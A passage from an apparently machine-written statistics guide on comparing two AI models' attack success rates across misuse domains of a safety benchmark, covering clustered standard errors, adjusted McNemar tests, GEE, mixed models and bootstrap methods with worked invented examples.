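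Shared difficulty rarely cancels completely, because rates can't fall below zero. Suppose the odds of a successful attack are always about 1.5 times as high for A as for B, which roughly matches their overall rates. The gap in percentage points will still vary by domain. Where B's rate is 2%, A's will be about 3%, a gap of 1 point. Where B's rate is 40%, A's will be about 51%, a gap of 11 points.

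A source of dependence affects the comparison when it affects the two models unequally. A badly written template that is ineffective against both models lowers both scores, so most of its effect cancels out of the difference between them. Refusal training is more likely to affect the difference, because two developers may concentrate on different domains. Judge errors that are more common on one model than on the other are also more likely to affect it.

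### Measured correlations

Most published figures concern scores. Miller calculated the standard errors of individual Anthropic models' scores on three benchmarks, with and without an adjustment for clustering. In DROP and RACE-H, which test reading comprehension, each cluster is a group of questions about the same passage. In MGSM, each cluster is one mathematics question in ten languages. The last two columns of the table follow from Miller's figures if the clusters within each benchmark are the same size.

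| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ratio of clustered to ordinary standard error | Design effect | Implied correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.28 |

The design effect is large on DROP partly because each passage has about 16 questions, compared with just over three on RACE-H. The implied correlation for DROP is probably somewhat too high, because its passages have different numbers of questions. Miller also gives a clustered formula for paired differences but reports no real values for them, so we can't use these ratios to estimate how much clustering would affect a comparison of two models.

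*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher correlations. Its benchmark tests whether language models can recommend repairs for industrial equipment, and 5,180 of its questions come from 118 rules written by experts. The paper estimates the correlation of scores within a rule at 0.872 to 0.914, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130 questions.

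Their other results do not fit such a high correlation. Their confidence intervals based on rules are 3.2 times as wide as those based on questions, which implies a design effect of about 10 and a correlation of about 0.2. They also report that accuracy varies between rules with a standard deviation of 0.222, and that chance alone would produce about 0.07. The square of 0.222 divided by the sum of the two squares is 0.91, almost exactly their correlation. They therefore seem to have measured the reliability of a rule's average over some 45 questions, which is much higher than the correlation between two single questions. Clustering by rule still matters a great deal when the correlation is 0.2.

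De Silva and colleagues also provide rare evidence of how strongly the differences between two models' scores correlate within a rule. They compared the top two models with a paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error. Treating every question as independent gave a t-statistic of 1.43, and treating each rule as one observation gave 0.66. Since the average difference is similar in both tests, the ratio of the t-statistics implies a design effect near 5 and a correlation of about 0.1, roughly half the figure for scores. We would expect a lower correlation for differences if many of the same rules are hard for both models. But this estimate comes from only one pair of models, on questions about machinery.

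In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked four models to each write a research proposal for every one of 200 sets of research papers. A judge then compared the proposals in pairs, with six comparisons per set and 1,200 in total. When the researchers resampled whole sets instead of single comparisons, the confidence intervals for the models' ratings became 11% to 27% wider, equivalent to a design effect of 1.2 to 1.6. Part of this widening occurs because each proposal appears in three of the six comparisons, which wouldn't happen with only two models.

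Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found almost no effect of clustering in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Each judgment compares two models, so the result concerns differences between them. The median ratio of the clustered standard error to the ordinary one was 1.000, and Lee concludes that correlation doesn't explain why small differences are hard to detect. However, Lee clustered judgments by prompt, and over 99.9% of the clusters contain a single judgment, so clustering could barely change the standard error. The result also can't show whether judgments on related prompts are correlated.

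Lee's sensitivity analysis shows how much a small correlation could matter. For a comparison that needs 1,051 independent judgments, Lee calculates how many it would need if all the judgments belonged to one cluster. The number rises to 1,174 with a correlation of 0.0001, and no number is enough with a correlation of 0.001.

Evidence from safety testing is more limited. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks, reports an intracluster correlation of 0.693 for whether an attempt succeeds, with each harmful behaviour as a cluster. This figure is for scores, and it describes repeated attempts on the same behaviour rather than different items in a domain. It is also based on a model of log-odds, which usually gives higher correlations than the yes-or-no results. Still, when the researchers ran the same attack twice with no defence, the two sets of results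 had a correlation of 0.62, so repeated attempts on one item provide much less information than attempts on new items.

In the MLCommons figures, success rates under attack range only from 14.78% to 22.66% across hazard categories. By a rough calculation, the category can therefore account for at most about 1% of the variance in results, a correlation of 0.01. This estimate, too, is for scores rather than differences between systems. The rates also combine several systems, so one system's weakness in a category may offset another's strength. The gap between two systems could still vary widely by hazard, as it does in the pattern of separate weaknesses.

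No safety benchmark appears to have published the correlation of paired differences within domains. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found that none reported the dependence between results. The value of 0.1 for A and B is therefore an assumption. The machinery benchmark makes it plausible, but an evaluator would do better to calculate the correlation from an earlier comparison or a pilot.

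### Choosing the cluster

A benchmark usually has several levels of grouping, for example five attempts per prompt, four paraphrases per request, several requests per template and several templates per domain. The evaluator has to decide which of these groups to treat as independent.

Many researchers treat all responses to the same prompt or original request as one cluster. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) gave six models the same 600 prompts. When combining results across models, it resampled prompts and kept each prompt's six answers together, since those answers are not independent. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 items and generated 84 responses for each, with different paraphrases, framings and models. Its resampling kept all 84 responses to an item together, so the analysis had 20 clusters instead of 1,680 independent responses.

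Kaur recommends counting a whole campaign as one trial when the attacks adapt to the model's answers. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, has made one attempt to break the model. A second independent trial has to start again with no information from the first.

A standard error that allows any correlation within a domain also accounts for correlation among paraphrases and repeated attempts, because these smaller groups sit inside the domain. Clustering by domain leaves fewer clusters, 20 instead of perhaps 100 template families, which makes the standard error itself less reliable.

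Clustering by domain is not enough if the items also share a grouping that cuts across domains. Suppose the evaluator wraps requests from every domain in the same ten role-play stories. If B is vulnerable to one of the stories, that weakness will affect its results in both fraud and chemical weapons, and clustering by domain won't account for the connection. The evaluator then has to allow for both groupings or limit the conclusion to those ten stories.

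### Domains as a sample or as the complete set

Statisticians disagree about whether correlation within domains is enough to justify clustering by domain. Economists commonly advise using larger clusters when in doubt, on the grounds that this is at worst harmless. Abadie, Athey and colleagues argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) that larger clusters can do harm, and that the data alone can't determine whether to cluster.

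"When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?" gives two reasons to cluster standard errors. Researchers may have sampled clusters from a larger population of clusters, or they may have assigned a treatment to whole clusters. The second reason doesn't apply to models A and B, because both receive every item. The first applies if the benchmark leaves out domains of interest, so the decision to cluster by domain depends on that.

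Abadie and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated population of 10 million units in 100 clusters. The treatment effect is +1 in half of the clusters and −1 in the other half, so it averages zero. Their random sample of about 100,000 units included all 100 clusters. The correlation within clusters was only 0.001 for both the treatment and the residuals (the part of the outcomes that the regression didn't explain). Yet the clustered standard error was 0.100, while the ordinary one was 0.004. As with the separate weaknesses of A and B, the effect varied between clusters even though the correlation within them was near zero.

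In this case, though, the smaller standard error was correct. Any new sample would come from the same 100 clusters, so the variation between clusters adds no uncertainty about the population's average. When Abadie and colleagues repeated the sampling 10,000 times, the 95% intervals based on ordinary standard errors were accurate, while those based on clustered standard errors were much too wide.

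For A and B, the standard error depends heavily on this choice. If the 20 domains are a small sample from many possible kinds of misuse, the standard error is 3.1 points, because another evaluator might have chosen 20 others with a different average gap. If the 20 domains are the complete set of interest, the evaluator can treat them as strata, which are fixed groups that are each sampled separately. Only the variance within domains then contributes to the standard error, which is the square root of 0.123/400, or about 1.75 points. This is slightly smaller than the 1.8 points for 400 unrelated items, because every repetition of the evaluation would cover the same domains in the same proportions.

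An intermediate case is a benchmark that covers a random 20 of 40 domains of interest. Half of the between-domain part of the variance then remains, and the standard error is about 2.5 points. The usual clustered standard error would still be 3.1 points, because it assumes that the sampled clusters are a small fraction of the population.

*DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of how training affects dangerous behaviour in models, treats domains as fixed. It resamples prompts within each of its eight hazard dimensions but never leaves a dimension out. This makes sense when a list of hazards defines what the evaluator wants to measure. A company checking compliance with the 20 prohibited uses in its own policy can also treat them as fixed, because the policy prohibits no others.

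Treating domains as fixed doesn't make the items within them independent. If the fraud items consist of four templates with five versions each, the evaluator still has to cluster by template within the domain, unless the four templates are also the only ones of interest.

Fixed domains also need explicit weights. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that averaging over requests and averaging over categories give different results when the categories differ in size. For example, air handling units make up 58% of De Silva and colleagues' questions. The leading model scores 77.4% when every question counts equally but 73.5% when every equipment type does, and the models in second and third place swap positions. The domains in the running example all have 20 items, so both averages give the same gap.

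Treating domains as fixed makes it harder to defend a general claim that B is safer than A, since attackers aren't limited to the benchmark's list. Clustering by domain fits that claim better, but it relies on the assumption that the domains were drawn at random from all possible misuse. Benchmark designers usually choose domains because they are familiar or important. The clustered standard error estimates how much the result would vary if the domains had been drawn at random, which is probably the best available guide to untested domains.

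The evaluator should decide whether to treat the domains as fixed or as a sample before seeing the results. An observed gap of 6 points is 3.4 standard errors from zero if the domains are fixed, which is clearly significant, but only 1.9 if they are a sample, which is just short of the 5% threshold.

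## Tests that allow for clustering

Suppose an evaluator regards the 20 domains as a sample of possible misuse but runs McNemar's test as though the 400 items were independent. With a design effect of 2.9, the true standard error of the gap between A and B is √2.9, or about 1.7, times the one used in the test. The test's threshold of 1.96 standard errors is therefore only 1.96/1.7, or about 1.15, true standard errors. If A and B have the same overall attack success rate, the test will still find a significant difference about 25% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%.

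Adding prompts to the same domains makes this worse, because the standard error in the test shrinks with every added prompt while the variation between domains stays the same. With 100 prompts per domain instead of 20, and the same correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9 and the false-positive rate is about 55%. Even a design effect of 1.5 more than doubles the false-positive rate, to 11%.

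The uncorrected test also seems more powerful than it should. When the true gap is 6 points, it gives a significant result about 77% of the time, compared with about half the time for a test with the correct standard error. The extra detections come from the same low threshold that produces the false positives.

### A standard error from domain totals

The usual remedy is to calculate the standard error from domain totals. Let D be the paired difference on an item, D̄ its average over all n items, and δ the true gap. For each domain c, add up how far its items lie from the true gap:

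U_c = sum of (D − δ) over the items in domain c

The error in the estimated gap, D̄ − δ, is the sum of these totals divided by n. If the domains are independent, the variances of their totals add up, whatever happens inside each domain. Each total averages zero, so its variance is the average of its square. The evaluator doesn't know δ or that average, and uses D̄ and the observed square instead:

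SE = (1/n) × √(sum over domains of [sum of (D − D̄) within the domain]²)

Miller gives the same formula for clustered paired differences, written as a sum over all pairs of items within each cluster. Squaring a domain's total produces those pairs, including the covariances between different items that cause the design effect.

The evaluator doesn't have to estimate an intracluster correlation, and the correlation can differ between domains. However, a single squared total is a very poor estimate of one domain's variance. Only the sum over many domains is reliable, so the quality of the standard error depends much more on the number of domains (20) than on the number of items (400).

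Miller derives the formula from a regression on only a constant. An evaluator can therefore get the standard error from statistical software by regressing the paired differences on a constant and requesting clustered standard errors. Many programs also multiply the variance by K/(K − 1) or a similar factor, where K is the number of clusters, so their results may differ slightly from a hand calculation.

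In an invented example from Miller's paper, two models differ by 2.7 points on MGSM, a benchmark that contains each mathematics question in ten languages. The clustered standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −6.1 to 0.7. If the evaluator treated the ten versions of each question as independent, the standard error would be about 1.0 and the difference would be significant.

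The evaluator needs the item-level results of both models for this calculation. Miller also gives a shortcut for ordinary paired standard errors, which combines each model's own standard error with the correlation between their item scores. The shortcut doesn't work for clustered standard errors, because those depend on the correlation between the models' domain totals. In the shared-difficulty pattern described earlier, where the gap was 6 points in every domain, the shortcut would give a standard error of 6.3 points instead of the correct 1.8.

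### Eight domains by hand

The following invented results are for a smaller evaluation of two other models, also called A and B, with eight domains of ten prompts each. The second and third columns show the number of prompts on which the attack succeeded against only one model.

| Domain | Only A | Only B | Difference | Difference minus 1.5 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3.5 | 12.25 |
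| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −3.5 | 12.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2.5 | 6.25 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| Total | 17 | 5 | 12 | 0 | 46 |

The estimated gap is 12/80, or 15 percentage points. McNemar's statistic, in its squared form, is 12²/22, or 6.55, which gives a p-value of about 0.01.

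The clustered standard error is calculated from the total difference in each domain, which averages 1.5, or 0.15 per item. The squared deviations from 1.5 add up to 46, so the standard error is √46/80, or 8.5 points, compared with 5.6 if the items are treated as independent. The gap is 1.77 clustered standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.08 under the normal distribution.

A t-test on the domain means treats the evaluation as eight observations. The gaps in the eight domains are 50, 40, 30, −20, 0, −10, 30 and 0 points. Their standard deviation is 25.6 points, and dividing it by √8 gives a standard error of 9.1. The t-statistic is 15/9.1, or 1.66. With seven degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.14.

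Durkalski's test, one of several adjusted versions of McNemar's test, squares the domain differences without first subtracting their average. The differences 5, 4, 3, −2, 0, −1, 3 and 0 add up to 12 and their squares add up to 64, so the statistic is 12²/64, or 2.25, with a p-value of about 0.13.

McNemar's test gives a much smaller p-value because it treats the 22 discordant pairs as 22 independent coin tosses, of which 17 went against A. But 15 of those 17 come from only four domains, and in six of the eight domains every discordant pair favours the same model. If the tosses were independent and fair, the squared domain differences would add up to about 22 on average. They add up to 64, 2.9 times as much, and dividing McNemar's statistic of 6.55 by 2.9 gives Durkalski's statistic of 2.25. The ratio 64/22 is in effect an estimate of the design effect from the data.

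The three calculations that allow for clustering differ from each other for less important reasons. Durkalski's test measures the spread of the domain differences around zero, their average under the null hypothesis, while the other two measure it around the observed average. The t-test also corrects for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only eight domains. The calculation that gave 0.08 lacks this small-sample correction, so its p-value is probably too low.

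If the eight domains are a sample, these results don't establish that A is more vulnerable in general. If they are the only domains of interest and the prompts within them are independent, the evidence that A is more vulnerable in those domains is strong, as McNemar's test suggests.

### Four adjusted versions of McNemar's test

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare two diagnostic methods on several teeth, eyes or glands of each patient, because results from the same patient are alike. *Statistical Methods for Analyzing Clustered Matched Pair Data* (Gopstein, 2018) documents an R package, clust.bin.pair, with four tests for such data. All four compare their statistic with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. In the formulas below, d is the number of "only A" items minus the number of "only B" items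 in a cluster, n is the number of items in the cluster, K is the number of clusters, and the sums run over clusters.

Eliasziw and Donner (1991) divide McNemar's statistic by a factor much like the design effect, which depends on an intracluster correlation. For the eight domains, the analysis-of-variance method described earlier gives a correlation of 0.17 for the paired differences. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.17, or about 2.5, and the adjusted statistic is about 2.6. Eliasziw and Donner's own two estimators of the correlation would give somewhat different values. Wu (2021) argues in *A robust adjustment to McNemar test when the data are clustered* that an evaluator can't calculate the first when there are few discordant pairs, and that the second can be wrong even in large samples if the data don't follow a Dirichlet-multinomial distribution. Wu proposes a different correlation,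 estimated from concordant as well as discordant pairs, and reports similar power.

Obuchowski (1998) avoids estimating a correlation. McCarthy (2007), in *Adjustment to the McNemar's Test for the Analysis of Clustered Matched-Pair Data*, sets out the original calculation. It takes the clustered variance of each method's success rate, adds the two, subtracts twice their covariance, and multiplies by K/(K − 1). Each variance measures deviations from the average of the two success rates, as the null hypothesis implies. That average cancels out when one method's deviations are subtracted from the other's, which leaves the short formula that clust.bin.pair uses:

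X² = [(K − 1)/K] × (Σd)² / Σd²

For the eight domains, this is 7/8 of 2.25, or 1.97.

Durkalski, Palesch and colleagues (2003), in *Analysis of clustered matched-pair data*, designed their test for clusters that vary in size, correlation and success rate, because they found that some earlier adjustments performed inconsistently on such data. They first divide each cluster's difference by its number of items:

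X² = (Σ d/n)² / Σ (d/n)²

McCarthy states in the introduction that this test assumes constant correlation within clusters. The formula does not require this, and McCarthy later describes the test as free of the assumption.

Yang, Sun and Hardin (2010) modified Obuchowski's test in *A note on the tests for clustered matched-pair binary data*. Obuchowski's variance measures the spread of the differences around zero, so it is too large when there is a real gap. The modification appears to replace Σd² with the average of the spread around zero and the spread around the estimated gap, since this reproduces their published result on a set of medical scans. For the eight domains, the average is (64 + 46)/2 = 55, and the statistic is 7/8 × 144/55 = 2.29.

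The table below adds two medical data sets with published results, which clust.bin.pair uses to check its code. The first compares PET and SPECT scans of 51 glands in 21 patients. In the second, 29 psychiatrists and their 135 patients separately judged whether an issue was relevant to the patient.

| Test | Equal weight for each | Eight domains | Scans | Psychiatrists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar | Item | 6.55 | 4.50 | 11.85 |
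| Eliasziw and Donner | Item | about 2.6 | 3.66 | 10.23 |
| Yang and co-authors | Item | 2.29 | 3.13 | 8.43 |
| Obuchowski | Item | 1.97 | 2.86 | 7.19 |
| Durkalski and co-authors | Cluster | 2.25 | 2.32 | 7.54 |

On the scans, only McNemar's test is significant. McCarthy reports p-values of 0.034 for McNemar's test, 0.090 for Obuchowski's and 0.128 for Durkalski's. The psychiatrists' data are significant under all five tests, so adjusting for clustering doesn't change that conclusion.

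In all three columns, the modified test of Yang and co-authors gives a larger statistic than Obuchowski's original, so a gap is more likely to reach significance with it, whether or not the gap is real. The R package uses the modified test by default. When the clusters are equal in size, Obuchowski's statistic is (K − 1)/K times Durkalski's. With 20 domains of 20 prompts, it would be 5% smaller, which matters only near the significance threshold. When the clusters vary in size, either statistic can be larger. Obuchowski's is larger on the scans, and Durkalski's is larger on the psychiatrists' data.

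When domains differ in size, the choice of test also affects which average gap is being tested. Obuchowski's test gives every prompt equal weight, while Durkalski's gives every domain equal weight. The two averages differ if the gap tends to be larger or smaller in bigger domains, which statisticians call informative cluster size. *Estimating marginal association between paired outcomes in clustered data* (2026) uses research on this problem to analyze dental disease, where people with the worst teeth often have the fewest left. In a benchmark, the number of prompts per domain usually reflects how easy they were to write, which is a poor reason to give a domain more weight. The evaluator should decide on the weights before choosing a test that uses them.

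None of these tests measures how often the two sides of a comparison disagree. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* (Melnikova, Wu and colleagues, 2013) compared the answers of 33 cancer patients with those a relative of each gave to the same questions, using Durkalski's test with each patient and relative as a cluster. Patients and relatives disagreed on 12% of the questions about exposure to hazards and 13% of those about smoking. The test statistic was 0.15 for exposure and 5.57 for smoking, because the disagreements about exposure went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Two AI models can likewise have the same attack success rate but fail on different prompts.

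A confidence interval should accompany the test, but the two can conflict. McCarthy's interval for Durkalski's method uses the spread around the estimated gap, while the test uses the spread around zero. For the eight domains, the interval runs from −1.6 to 31.6 points. With eight equal domains, a Durkalski statistic between 2.6 and 3.84 is non-significant even though the interval excludes zero. The t-test avoids this conflict because its interval uses the same standard error.

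### Estimating equations

Generalised estimating equations, or GEE, extend regression to clustered data. The evaluator enters one row per item and model, with the result as the outcome and the model's identity as the predictor. The method estimates the average effect over all items. The evaluator also specifies a working correlation, which is a guess about how results within a cluster are correlated. GEE calculates standard errors from the cluster totals, so they remain valid in large samples even if the guess is wrong.

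The simplest version models the probability of a successful attack directly and sets the working correlation to zero. Its estimate is the difference between the two rates, 6 percentage points in the running example, and its standard error is the same as Miller's. The logistic version estimates an odds ratio instead. The odds of a successful attack are 0.20/0.80 for A and 0.14/0.86 for B, so the ratio is 1.54. Both versions need enough independent clusters for their standard errors to be reliable.

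GEE is most useful when the evaluator has to do more than subtract one rate from another, such as adjust for the language of the prompt. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the difference between two rates when some results are missing. In an attack evaluation, results could be missing if some requests to one of the models timed out.

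The software will accept any variable as the cluster, so it is easy to choose the wrong one. To allow for correlation within domains, the evaluator has to enter the domain. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (2026) tested five language models on the same 100 questions about orthodontics. To compare groups of items, it used GEE with the item as the cluster, because the five answers to each question are related. For A and B, clustering by item would only account for the pairing. Two fraud prompts would still count as independent, and the standard error would be 1.8 points instead of 3.1.

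### Mixed logistic models

A mixed logistic model represents the sources of correlation explicitly by giving each item and each domain its own difficulty on the log-odds scale. It usually assumes that these difficulties follow a normal distribution. The model estimates how much higher the odds of success are for A than for B on the same item.

This odds ratio is generally larger than the one from GEE. Suppose that on every item the odds of a successful attack are r times as high for A as for B, and that the two results on an item are otherwise independent. Let a and b be the probabilities that the attack succeeds against A and against B on a given item. The attack succeeds only against A with probability a(1 − b) and only against B with probability b(1 − a). The ratio of the first probability to the second is r, whatever the item's difficulty. An evaluator can therefore estimate r by dividing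 the number of discordant pairs in which the attack succeeded only against A by the number in which it succeeded only against B, which gives 40/16, or 2.5. A mixed model would give a similar figure.

Both odds ratios, 2.5 and 1.54, are correct. The first compares the models on a single item, and the second compares their overall rates, which average over items that are nearly always refused and items that nearly always succeed. A reader who wants to know how many more attacks will succeed needs the overall rates. An evaluator who reports 2.5 without explanation will make the gap look larger than it is.

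A common version of the model gives each domain its own difficulty but assumes the same odds ratio everywhere. This doesn't solve the clustering problem, because it accounts only for difficulty that A and B share, which pairing has already removed. For the eight domains, such a model would essentially compare 17 discordant pairs with 5 and give a p-value of about 0.02, close to McNemar's. To account for clustering, the evaluator also has to add a random slope, which lets the difference between A and B vary by domain. This variation is hard to estimate from eight domains, several of which have only one or two discordant pairs, and the software may report no variation when there is some.

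A mixed model is more attractive when the groupings cross, for example when the same ten role-play stories appear in all domains, because it can include a separate effect for each grouping. It can also estimate how much of the variation comes from each grouping. But it depends on more assumptions than GEE or Miller's formula, including one about how the effects are distributed.

### The cluster bootstrap

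The cluster bootstrap replaces the formula with resampling. For the running example, the evaluator would:

1. Draw 20 domains at random from the 20 in the benchmark, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the items in each drawn domain, with the results of both models.
3. Calculate the gap between A and B.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the gaps as the confidence interval.

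The bootstrap assumes that domains are independent and that the benchmark has enough of them to represent the domains it leaves out. It doesn't require a model of the correlation within domains. For the gap between two rates, it has little advantage over the formula. With the eight equal domains, the standard deviation of the bootstrap gaps is 8.5 points, exactly the same as Miller's standard error. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated. A ratio of two attack success rates, or the gap in a weighted safety score, might be complicated enough.

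Some researchers resample at two levels. *Accelerated stress CMR for the detection of significant coronary artery disease*, which compares two ways of scanning the heart, repeated its main analysis with the modified Obuchowski test. For the confidence intervals, it drew patients at random and then drew blood vessels at random within each patient. For attack success rates, drawing whole domains is enough, because a domain's average already reflects the particular prompts in it. Drawing prompts again within each domain would add that variation a second time. With the eight domains, this would raise the standard error from 8.5 to 9.8 points. If the items were independent, it would roughly double the variance.

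### Several attempts on each item

If the evaluator makes five attempts per item against each model, the simplest approach is to take the difference between each item's success rates against A and B. The paired difference can then take values such as 0.4, and Miller's formula, the t-test on domain means and the cluster bootstrap work unchanged. GEE with the domain as the cluster also works unchanged, whether the evaluator enters item averages or single attempts.

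Pooling the attempts as if they were separate items is a serious error. Miller notes that the resulting standard error is wrong even in large samples, because answers to the same question are not independent draws. In the extreme case where each model always responds the same way to a given prompt, five attempts provide no more information than one. McNemar's test on the pooled results would nevertheless count 200 discordant pairs in one direction and 80 in the other, instead of 40 and 16, and z would rise from 3.2 to 7.2, while the clustered standard error would not change.

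McNemar's test has a further problem with repeated attempts, because there is no natural way to pair them. Suppose three of five attempts succeed against A and one succeeds against B. If the success against B is paired with a success against A, there are two discordant pairs, both with a success only against A. If it is paired with a failure against A, there are four discordant pairs, three with a success only against A and one with a success only against B. The result of the test therefore depends on the order of the attempts, which is arbitrary. Eliasziw and Donner's adjustment starts from McNemar's statistic and has the same defect.

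Obuchowski's and Durkalski's tests avoid this problem because they use only the difference between the two counts, which is 2 in both cases. The modified Obuchowski test should avoid it too. For these tests, clust.bin.pair accepts only whole numbers, so the evaluator has to enter counts of attempts rather than item averages. If A and B had different numbers of attempts per item, the evaluator would have to apply the formulas directly to the averages.

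Another option is to reduce the attempts to one yes-or-no result per item, for example by counting the item as a success if any of the five attempts works. All the tests can then be used again, but they compare the models on that rule, and the gap between the models may differ from the gap in their average success rates.

A mixed model can be fitted to individual attempts, but it needs a term for items that may be unusually easy to attack on one model and not on the other. Omitting this term amounts to assuming that repeated attempts on an item are independent given its shared difficulty, and the standard errors will be too small. With one attempt per item, the evaluator can't separate this variation from the randomness of a single response, but repeated attempts make it possible to estimate both.

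## Testing with few clusters

Safety benchmarks often have only about 7 to 20 domains, but the theory behind the clustered standard error requires many. On the eight-domain data, accounting for the small number of domains raised the p-value from 0.08 to 0.14. The small number matters only when the domains are a sample of possible misuse rather than the complete set of interest.

### Why the standard error is too small and unstable

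The clustered formula measures how far each domain's total lies from the observed average gap rather than the true gap. Because the observed average is calculated from the same domains, it fits them better than the true gap does, so the deviations are too small. With K domains of equal size, the estimated variance is on average (K − 1)/K of the true variance, which makes it 5% too small with 20 domains and 12.5% too small with eight.

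Multiplying by K/(K − 1) removes this bias, but the estimate still depends on only K values, one squared total per domain. If the domain totals are roughly normally distributed, 95% of standard errors estimated from 20 domains fall between about 0.7 and 1.3 times the true value. In the running example, the true value is 3.1 points, so that range runs from about 2.1 to 4.1 points. With eight domains, it widens to between 0.5 and 1.5 times the true value. When the estimate is too low, a gap that chance could easily produce can look statistically significant.

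Unequal domain sizes make both problems worse. Suppose one of the 20 domains contains 200 of the 400 prompts and the other 19 share the rest, with the same correlation of 0.1. The large domain has half the weight in the average gap. If A does unusually badly in it, the average moves half as far as the domain's own gap, so the domain's measured deviation from the average is only half as large as it should be. The true standard error is about 6.2 points, but the estimated variance averages only about a third of the true value.

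*Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), describes simulations in which one cluster held half of the sample. Adding more small clusters increased the false-positive rate, which approached 50% with 201 clusters. Such a sample is realistic in economics because about half of all US companies are incorporated in Delaware. A benchmark with one dominant domain would have the same problem.

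No number of clusters guarantees a reliable test, although textbooks sometimes suggest that 42 or 50 is enough. MacKinnon and colleagues report that the usual test can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases and unreliable with 200 in unfavourable ones. Very small clusters do little harm in themselves, but they barely add to the effective number of clusters. A sample with 25 large clusters and 15 tiny ones behaves much like one with 25 clusters, and a sample with 5 large clusters and 15 tiny ones behaves like one with 5.

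The effective number of clusters is one measure of the imbalance. For an average over items, its simplest version is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of items in each domain. Twenty equal domains give 20. If ten have 30 prompts and ten have 10, the effective number is 16, a modest loss. If one of the 20 domains has half the prompts and the other 19 split the rest equally, it is 3.8.

### The t distribution and bias-reduced variances

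The simplest remedy is to replace the threshold of 1.96 with one from the t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.09 for 20 domains and 2.36 for eight. The new threshold allows for the instability of the standard error, and the test is exact if the domains are equal in size and their totals follow a normal distribution with the same variance. In the running example, a gap of 6 points with a standard error of 3.1 has a p-value of about 0.07 instead of 0.056. The correction lowers power from about 48% to 44%.

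The t distribution doesn't correct the downward bias that comes from unequal domains. Two adjusted variance estimators, CR2 and CR3, do this by enlarging the deviations of domains that pull the average towards themselves. For a simple average gap, the adjustment depends only on w, a domain's share of all items:

- CR2 divides the domain's squared deviation by 1 − w.
- CR3 divides it by (1 − w)², then multiplies the sum over domains by (K − 1)/K.

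If the domains are equal in size, both estimators reduce to the ordinary formula with the factor K/(K − 1). For the eight-domain data, both give a standard error of 9.1 points, the same as the t-test on domain means, so an evaluator with equal domains gains nothing from them. But when one domain has half of the prompts, CR2 doubles that domain's squared deviation and CR3 quadruples it. In the example with 200 prompts in one domain, the ordinary formula's estimate averages 34% of the true variance, CR2's about 60% and CR3's about 104%.

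An estimate that is right on average can still be very unstable. MacKinnon and colleagues cite simulations in which the largest cluster held almost 53% of the observations. Tests based on CR3 produced far fewer false positives than those based on CR2 or the ordinary formula, but all three produced too many. Some software therefore also estimates the degrees of freedom from the data, and the result can be much lower than K − 1. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend this mainly as a check on other methods.

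CR3 is equivalent to a jackknife, in which the evaluator leaves out one domain at a time, recalculates the gap and measures how much it moves. The recalculated gaps also show whether the result depends on a single domain, which a standard error does not show. In the eight-domain data, the gap of 15 points falls to 10 without the first domain and rises to 20 without the fourth.

### Flipping the signs of whole domains

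The wild cluster bootstrap estimates how the test statistic behaves when there is no difference, instead of taking its distribution from theory. For the gap between A and B, the evaluator would:

1. Calculate the gap and divide it by its clustered standard error to get t.
2. Multiply all the paired differences in each domain by 1 or −1, choosing the sign at random once per domain.
3. Recalculate the gap, the standard error and t from the altered data.
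4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. MacKinnon and colleagues suggest 9,999.
5. Take as the p-value the share of repetitions in which t is at least as far from zero as in the real data.

Changing the sign for a whole domain preserves the correlation among its prompts. Each repetition also keeps the real domain sizes, an advantage over the ordinary cluster bootstrap, which draws domains at random. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend some version of this method for almost every clustered regression. The method is less accurate when clusters are few or differ greatly. It also fails when only a few clusters receive a treatment, but this doesn't affect the comparison of A and B, because both models receive every prompt in every domain.

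With few domains, the evaluator can run an exact sign-flip test by going through every combination of signs instead of drawing them at random. If each domain is as likely to favour A by a given amount as to favour B by the same amount, all combinations are equally likely, so the p-value is the share of combinations in which the average gap is at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. When the domains are equal in size, t and the average gap rank the combinations in the same order, so the exact test and the bootstrap agree.

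The domain differences in the eight-domain data are 5, 4, 3, −2, 0, −1, 3 and 0, which add up to 12. Flipping the sign of a zero changes nothing, so the six nonzero differences give 2⁶ = 64 distinct sign combinations. Six of them give a total of 12 or more and six give −12 or less, so the p-value is 12/64, or about 0.19. The corresponding 95% confidence interval runs from −10 to 40 points, compared with −6 to 36 from the t-test.

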